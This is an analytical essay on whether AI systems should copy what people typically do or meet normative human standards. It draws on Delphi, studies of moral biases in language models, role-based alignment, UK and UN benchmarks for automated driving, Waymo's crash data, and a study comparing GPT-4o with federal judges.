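She says she wants no cake but often eats a lot of it. Her pattern of regret suggests that she would be happiest with one slice.

However, regret doesn't reliably show which choices were mistakes. Someone with anorexia may regret every meal, and an assistant that trusted this regret would help them starve. A man who drove home drunk and arrived safely may regret nothing. A gambler may regret a sensible bet because it lost. In each case, we overrule the person's judgment by appealing to another standard, such as health, safety or the odds. Regret is a useful default guide, but we need such standards to decide when to disregard it.

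A more ambitious plan is to collect many statements about what people value, have other people label the lies and biases, and train a system to discount them. According to the post, the labels are human opinions too, and the labelers may be just as biased.

The post also gives an example of how much we rely on our sense of what matters when we decide what counts as a bias. People offer more for a product after hearing a high random number, and nearly everyone calls this a bias. If they offer more because the seller complimented them, this is less clearly a mistake. If the exchange is also being broadcast, paying more to someone who has been nice to you seems quite rational. In each case, something other than the product changed the offer. We call only the random number irrelevant because we think people care about compliments and reputation but not about random numbers. The post acknowledges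 that other people and cultures could judge these cases differently.

### From what people do to what they should do

With moral questions, even perfect knowledge of what people want would not be enough. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with a short argument:

- Few people tell the truth.
- Therefore, not telling the truth is ethical.

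We can't conclude that something is right from the fact that people choose it, because that fact includes no claim about what is ethical. Elqayam and Evans found this gap between "is" and "ought" in research on reasoning, and it applies equally to a machine that learns its values by watching people.

Adding a premise such as "machines ought to have the values we observe in people" would make the argument valid, but the premise is hard to believe. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) points out that most people cheat a little, and that whole societies have practiced slavery. People also don't want to have all the values they observe in one another. For example, few of us would choose a machine that is as honest as the average person over one that is always honest.

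Developers can try to show the machine only good behavior. One team built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right from pedestrians in a peaceful setting. Kim and colleagues suggest that on a crowded New York street it would have learned to jostle and become a "demon wheelchair". Choosing a peaceful setting is a reasonable way to train a wheelchair, but the trainers are then deciding what counts as good behavior, and they should be able to defend that decision.

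The same problem affects the Moral Machine, a website that has collected more than 30 million answers from over 180 countries about whom a self-driving car should save. If a society values members of some ethnic group less, a car that followed that society's answers would too. The designers avoided this by leaving race out of the scenarios. Kim and colleagues say the result is neither an accurate picture of the culture nor a sound ethical standard, because nobody examined the remaining preferences in the same way.

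Their own proposal still relies heavily on observation. A principle supplies a test, and facts about people determine whether an action passes it. Suppose an ambulance driver wants to use the siren on every trip, even without an emergency, because it gets the ambulance there sooner. One of their principles requires that a plan could still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it. This plan fails because other drivers would probably start to ignore sirens if all ambulances used them on every trip. We can learn how drivers would react by studying them, but we can't get the principle that way.

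Local custom can similarly affect which action is right. In some places, drivers pull out of a side street into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect it and make room. In other places, the same move would cause a crash. A self-driving car should therefore behave differently in the two places, although the principle of avoiding harm is the same in both.

The proposal is weaker in how it derives its principles. Kim and colleagues start from the idea that a good reason for one person is a good reason for anyone in the same position. By this test, stealing a watch from an open display is wrong because shops would lock up their watches if everyone did it. But suppose a thief steals only from shops that can't afford locks. If everyone did this, the shops still couldn't afford locks, so the plan seems to pass. Another of their principles forbids interfering with other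 people's plans, and it may rule out this theft. Still, we notice the loophole only because we are already sure that the theft is wrong. We seem to test principles partly by our ordinary moral judgments, even if those judgments can't replace the principles.

### Delphi and the crowd

Delphi is the best-known model trained on people's moral judgments. The dispute described earlier was about whether its verdicts describe people's moral views or set norms. Its developers have since defended it more fully, and its critics have added objections that would apply even if the data were perfect.

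Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give two reasons for teaching a machine morality from examples instead of rules. First, rules can conflict, as when a lie would spare a loved one's feelings, and a machine has no conclusive way to decide between them. Delphi, which learned from examples, handles some of these conflicts well. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Second, researchers who write rules have to rely heavily on their own values, while those who collect many people's judgments can rely on their own less.

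Jiang and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that patterns in people's judgments about many cases could reveal their underlying morality. Rawls later added that principles of justice must be able to correct those judgments, since a whole population can share a prejudice. Jiang and colleagues accept this, and say that a model like Delphi needs to be constrained by moral principles. Delphi's training data consist of 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white Americans.

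Delphi matched the crowd's label on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The researchers take this as evidence that ordinary language models have a limited moral sense. But the score measures agreement with people, and part of the gap may come from the ordinary models' unfamiliarity with the kind of answer the crowd gives. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples.

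The critics' later paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), calls such models "unsafe at any accuracy". One of its arguments concerns disagreement. Conflicting judgments are what we would expect in a description of a population, but a model that has to give one verdict must somehow choose between them. In the original project, three crowd workers rated whether each of the model's free-form answers was plausible, and the majority decided. Suppose only 40% of people would accept an answer. The chance that at least two out of three raters accept it is

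0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 ≈ 0.35

So about a third of such answers would pass, although most people reject them. A larger panel would fix that, but it would still turn a 60–40 split into a single verdict.

Talat and colleagues also argue that ethics develops through debate and dissent, so an average of today's opinions can't replace that process. An average taken before a reform would have counted the reformers' views as errors. Nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible for a verdict. Some of its verdicts aren't moral judgments, such as the true statement that drinking soy milk is bad if you are allergic to soy.

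Others seem to have no principle behind them. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi found it okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for your children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. A person who gave these answers would have to explain at what point the spending becomes wasteful.

Delphi's method of evaluation is still common. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, and say that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. Such a test can show that a model can predict people's moral judgments, as any moral adviser should be able to, but not that it would detect when those judgments are wrong.

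### A bias that people have less of

A model trained largely on human text and human ratings can also develop moral habits that few people share. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several language models' answers to 22 realistic dilemmas with those of 285 people from a representative US sample. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others the best overall outcome against a moral rule.

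The models were more altruistic than people were in the dilemmas about the common good. In the others, they showed a stronger *omission bias*, a tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting. In a classic example, people refuse a vaccine that would kill 5 children in 10,000, although the disease it prevents kills 10.

A further experiment found that most of the models, unlike people, had a bias towards answering "no" however the question was worded. Such a model would answer "no" when asked whether to report a colleague's fraud, and also when asked whether to keep quiet about it. Comparisons between models with and without fine-tuning suggested that both biases come from training models to be chatbots.

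A human-match score counts all three results against the models, including the altruism. A normative score depends on which norm is used. For a utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, refusing the vaccine is an error in people and a worse one in models, which refuse more often. But many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, and on their view a model that favors inaction more than people do could be right in some of the dilemmas. The habit of saying "no" is much easier to judge, because a model that advises you not to report the fraud and also advises you not to keep quiet about it has contradicted itself, whichever moral theory is correct.

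Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models exaggerate human biases. That describes the omission bias well, but not the models' tendency to say "no", which people in the study didn't have. Training on better human data might not remove that tendency.

### The case for asking people anyway

Even if typical judgments can be wrong, it is hard to show that any expert's answers should be the standard instead. Moral philosophers disagree about the basic theories, and *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites research finding that philosophers' judgments about cases are as vulnerable to irrelevant factors as other people's. We also have no record against which to check ethicists' answers, the way we can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather.

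A large crowd may also do better than its members. If 101 people judge a case independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. So typical judgments are good evidence where people have relevant experience and make different mistakes, and bad evidence where they share a prejudice. In 1838, delegates at Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. Kim and colleagues use this case to show that voting is a poor way to find out what is right. The vote also excluded the people it harmed most, which is a separate reason to doubt it.

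The best argument for consulting people is about power rather than accuracy. A company that builds one moral theory into a system used by a billion people has decided for all of them, even if the theory is correct. Gabriel argues that the main task is therefore to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, not to discover the true theory. DeepMind's (2020) summary of this work suggests voting and broad public deliberation as ways to choose these principles.

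This is a strong reason to ask people what rules they would accept, but a much weaker one to copy what they do. Someone who reads messages while driving may still vote to ban it, and would be right to. Whoever designs the process still has power, because they choose the participants, the questions and the method of counting. In a public vote, other people can see those choices and object to them, which they can't do if a developer quietly collects judgments from whoever is available.

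### What does the job require?

People may not need to settle all of ethics before deciding how a particular AI system should behave. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence of these, but AI systems shouldn't be aligned to the preferences themselves. It proposes instead that an AI system follow standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people affected agree on those standards.

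We already judge people this way. A good accountant won't hide a client's income, even if the client wants it hidden and many other accountants would do it. But the accountant doesn't have to tell the client which charity most deserves the money. The role limits both what the client can demand and how far the accountant's own moral views should intrude.

On this view, if Nora tells a grocery app to order a cake, the app should order it, because judging her diet is not part of its job. A coaching app she has asked to help her lose weight should remind her of her plan. An assistant working for a friend who is planning the party should find out what all the guests can eat. None of these systems needs to work out Nora's true reward function.

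Roles also help with a confusion in human ratings. *Beyond Preferences* distinguishes judging something good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. A teacher may think one essay is better as an essay but prefer another because its author has finally started to try. If developers train a model on the teacher's choices without knowing which question the teacher was answering, the model may wrongly learn that the preferred essay is better written.

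The weakness of this approach is that a role can be unjust or badly defined. For much of history, being a good servant meant never answering back. General-purpose assistants are also so new that there is little tradition to draw on, and one assistant may act as tutor, lawyer and friend within an hour. Until people agree on what such an assistant owes them, its developer will mostly define the role, perhaps with its own profits in mind. The requirement that the people affected agree to the standards is meant to prevent this, but it is hard to carry out.

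### Rules, habits and newcomers

Someone who takes on a role also has to learn the rules of a particular workplace, many of them unwritten. Models already predict many familiar norms well. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can learn a norm they couldn't have read about.

In one experiment, a newcomer joined agents that discussed difficult exam questions and followed an arbitrary rule, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". The others shared their reasoning only with agents that followed the rule. If the newcomer broke it, they gave no useful reply and did not explain why. Joining the discussion improved the newcomer's answers, so it had a reason to work out the rule.

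The newcomer mostly failed when it had only a record of its last ten debates, even with a Claude Sonnet model. It did much better with an added component that analyzed the other agents' messages and edited the newcomer's to match, though the results varied a lot between types of rule.

The researchers then gave the other agents some habits that nobody enforced, such as using the word "velmish". The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real rule better also copied more of the habits. They kept copying them even when the researchers penalized them for it. One agent's description of the rule listed the required symbol and all three irrelevant habits as if they were equally compulsory.

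The main experiments used a small model, Gemma-3 4B, as the newcomer, and a silent refusal gives little information about what went wrong. Stronger agents with more feedback may do better. But the mistake matters for any system that learns from what people around it do. On a hospital ward where staff wash their hands but silence alarms without checking them, an agent that can't tell a rule from a habit will learn both. An agent that learned only what the ward enforces would avoid that mistake, but if the ward punished nurses for reporting errors, the agent would learn not to report them.

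## Which human standard do regulators and courts apply to machines?

A machine that learns its rules from the people around it may also learn their bad habits, so regulators usually write the standard down. Many of these standards mention a human, but rarely a typical one. Driving is the best example, because regulators and companies compare self-driving cars with several kinds of human driver, and a car that drives better than one kind may drive worse than another.

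### The careful and competent driver

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorize a vehicle only if the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Act's section on the *Statement of safety principles* (2024) requires the Secretary of State for Transport to publish principles for judging this. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes roads safer.

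British criminal law already judges human drivers by a standard with almost the same wording. A driver commits careless driving by falling below the level expected of a competent and careful driver, however common the lapse is. The standard is therefore normative, although it is defined by describing a person.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, lists three standards that the official law reform bodies had considered:

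- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

The department chose the first option. It argues that this standard is stricter than average human driving, because average drivers include people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents still thought it too low for a machine that never gets tired. Companies replied that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way. In public workshops, people accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was above average.

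The draft doesn't say how often a careful and competent driver crashes. The department rejected a numerical target partly because early fleets will drive too few miles to test one. For example, in the US cities where Waymo runs robotaxis, human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. A trial fleet that crashed at the same rate would have an 81% chance of driving a million miles without a serious crash, so a clean record over that distance would be weak evidence of safety.

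The draft instead lists ten principles, mostly about behavior, such as obeying traffic laws and responding to hazards early. Under one of them, any data on human drivers should represent people who are unimpaired, pay attention and follow the rules. Evaluators would therefore apply a norm to the human sample before comparing a machine with it.

### A driver model in a regulation

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on highways at up to 130 km/h, and forbids them to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Under the regulation, engineers decide what is preventable by simulating how a competent and careful driver would respond when another car cuts in, brakes suddenly, or leaves the lane to reveal an obstacle. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the automated system must avoid it too.

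The regulation offers two models of this driver. When a car cuts in, the first model works as follows:

1. The other car moves more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane, which is as far as cars normally wander.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, which is a hard emergency stop.

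The driver brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds.

Suppose an automated car is traveling at 60 km/h when a car doing 20 km/h swerves in front of it. The gap shrinks by 11.1 meters every second, and the simulated driver needs this much room:

| Stage | Gap used up |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the risk and reacting (1.15 seconds) | 12.8 m |
| Braking builds up (0.6 seconds) | 6.2 m |
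| Full braking until the speeds match | 5.1 m |
| **Total** | **24.1 m** |

By this standard, the crash is preventable if the gap is 30 meters when the other car starts to leave its lane, but unpreventable if the gap is 20 meters. A computer that reacted in 0.2 seconds would need only 13.6 meters, so it could avoid both crashes. The regulation expects machines to avoid some crashes that the simulated driver can't, and it separately requires a system to avoid any collision that it safely can, even if the simulated driver would have reacted too slowly.

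The second model is meant to represent the same careful driver as the first, but here the driver anticipates trouble and starts by braking gently. This driver has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 4 m/s² for comfort or 6 m/s² in an emergency. In the same example, the driver has reason to brake once the gap is below about 49 meters, provided the other car is moving across fast enough to get in the way. The driver in the first model doesn't brake until the gap is below about 22 meters.

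### Comparing the models with real drivers

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes. The events came from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on public roads for two years. In each, another car cut in and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event from video, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model respond instead.

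The first model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three of the 38 events. The second braked substantially earlier than the volunteers, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first isn't the competent and careful driver it is meant to be, and the second is too careful.

The first model's result is more worrying. A careful driver shouldn't crash where ordinary people didn't, and if the benchmark is too slow, machines are excused for crashes that people avoid. The test was hard, though, because every volunteer in the sample had succeeded. The researchers also left out events in which the volunteer steered away, since the models can only brake.

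The criticism of the second model is less convincing, because the volunteers had all come close to crashing and a more careful driver might well have braked sooner. Still, if the model brakes when a car merely wobbles in its own lane, it does not represent careful driving well either.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. A system must match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). This time the careful driver is only a general concept. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of draft guidance, says manufacturers should explain how they apply that concept. They may use a simulated driver, a list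 of behaviors or both, and the guidance does not presume that any method is better. This avoids tying every car to a flawed equation, but it lets a manufacturer propose the model of a careful driver that its own car has to match.

### The average crash rate

The comparison that people hear about most uses neither of these drivers. Waymo compares its crash rate with that of everyone who drives in the same places, so the human figure is a baseline to beat. The latest results cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026:

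| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with human crashes in the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day because the public figures on human mileage are annual averages.

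It also raises the human injury rate, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Newer cars don't explain much of the gap either. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims and found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

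Waymo did the crash analysis itself, although it uses crash reports that the US regulator requires and publishes its data for others to check. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but its rate in Austin was higher than theirs. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, so the institute's lower figure doesn't contradict Waymo's.

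### The driver who is always attentive

When Waymo tests how well its system avoids collisions, it also compares the system with a much stricter standard, an imaginary driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON), meaning sober and already looking at the danger. Waymo can't give a crash rate for such a driver because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

A car could easily pass the first comparison and fail the second. Suppose people are sober and attentive for 90% of their miles and have 2 injury crashes per million miles while they are. For the other 10% they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and have 20. The average is then

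0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8

An automated car with 3 crashes per million miles would have 21% fewer than the average driver but 50% more than an attentive one. If it replaced all human drivers, there would be fewer crashes. But a passenger whose usual driver is always sober and attentive would be safer staying with that driver.

Waymo's actual injury crash rate is so low that it may well meet both standards. If attentive people drove 90% of human miles and were as safe as Waymo, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the other 10% of miles would have to produce about 84% of all human injury crashes. That share seems high, but we would need the missing mileage data to rule it out.

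The two comparisons also treat a single failure differently. When a car is measured against an average, it can make up for one crash by avoiding many others. A simulated driver is placed in the same situation as the car, so if a child steps into the road and an attentive driver would have stopped, a car that hits the child has failed, however good its record is.

| Comparison | Who produced it | What it holds constant | What it leaves out |
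|---|---|---|---|
| **The two UN driver models** | Japan's carmakers' association and European Commission researchers | The speeds, the gap and the other car's movements | Steering, and most other hazards |
| **Average crash rate** | Waymo, from police and mileage records | City, type of road and part of the city | Time of day, and whether people were sober and attentive |
| **Always-attentive driver** | Waymo | The situation, with a sober driver who is already looking | How often real drivers are in that state |

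### Judges, precedent and sympathy

Almost everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, but people disagree about how much better than humans a machine has to drive. When the task is judging, they also disagree about what counts as better.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a case that an earlier experiment had put to 31 US federal judges. It was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. There were four versions, because the experimenters varied two things:

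- whether the case materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically
- whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the human judges. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like a human judge, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a "formalist" judge, one that applies legal rules and ignores other considerations.

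Law students in the same experiment made decisions that resembled GPT-4o's. The model's human-match score would therefore be high against students and low against judges. Either way, GPT-4o would have been a poor guide for a lawyer predicting how those judges would rule on an appeal.

The experiment had only 31 judges, about eight per version. A sample that small can detect a large effect, such as the one sympathy apparently had, but could easily miss a moderate effect of precedent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that sympathy sways judges than that precedent does not.

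A Washington Post column that appears in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* says the result reveals either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. The case for fallibility is that the judges were swayed by what the column calls "legally irrelevant". Two defendants who did the same thing under the same law should get the same ruling, even if one has a more touching life story or a lawyer who tells it better. If that is the norm, then unlike the judges, GPT-4o followed it.

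Judges' departures from a rule can be defended as wisdom, because no legislature can foresee every situation and the law leaves judges some room to avoid an unjust result. A judge who feels uneasy about punishing a particular person may have noticed something the rule doesn't account for. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post published by Posner and Saran, argues that AI should support judges because human judgment adds something AI can't replicate. According to a note on the post, Anthropic's model Claude wrote it. In a later lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner himself said that models are unlikely to replace judges anytime soon.

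Which reading is right depends on whether the law allows sympathy to affect the decision the judge was making. A judge choosing a sentence can often consider a defendant's background, and a model that ignored it there would fail to apply the law. A judge deciding whether a statute covers an act usually can't consider it. The war crimes appeal tested only one kind of decision, so it can't show how a model would handle both. Researchers could test this by giving a model pairs of cases with the same sympathetic facts, where the model chooses a sentence in one case and decides the verdict in the other. A good judge would consider those facts only when sentencing. If GPT-4o ignored them in both cases and the human judges were swayed by them in both, each might get only one of the two decisions right.

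### The reasonable person

When courts judge people for negligence, they ask whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person would have, which can be more care than people typically take. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug companies didn't supply radios either, but the court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

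The reasonable person standard doesn't require perfection. A driver who never went above 10 mph would hit fewer people, but no court expects everyone to drive that slowly.

In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), the legal scholar Kevin Tobia tested how ordinary people understand the word "reasonable". He asked for the average, ideal and reasonable amounts of various things. The reasonable amount tended to fall between the other two. For example, if people think that landlords take ten days on average to repair a heater and ideally would take two, they might call five days reasonable. Tobia concludes that reasonableness is partly about what is common and partly about what is good.

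Britain's "careful and competent driver" standard fits this pattern fairly well, since such a driver is better than average but can still crash. That may be why workshop participants viewed the standard more favorably once they knew it was above average.

Tobia's evidence is about how people use a word, so it doesn't establish which standard a court ought to apply. It does help predict how a jury will decide whether someone acted reasonably. It also suggests a weakness in relying on ordinary usage. If landlords became slower and the average repair took 20 days, people would probably call a longer wait reasonable, although tenants would be just as cold. The same tendency could make the standard stricter on the roads. If automated cars make crashes much rarer, people may come to expect more care from human drivers too.
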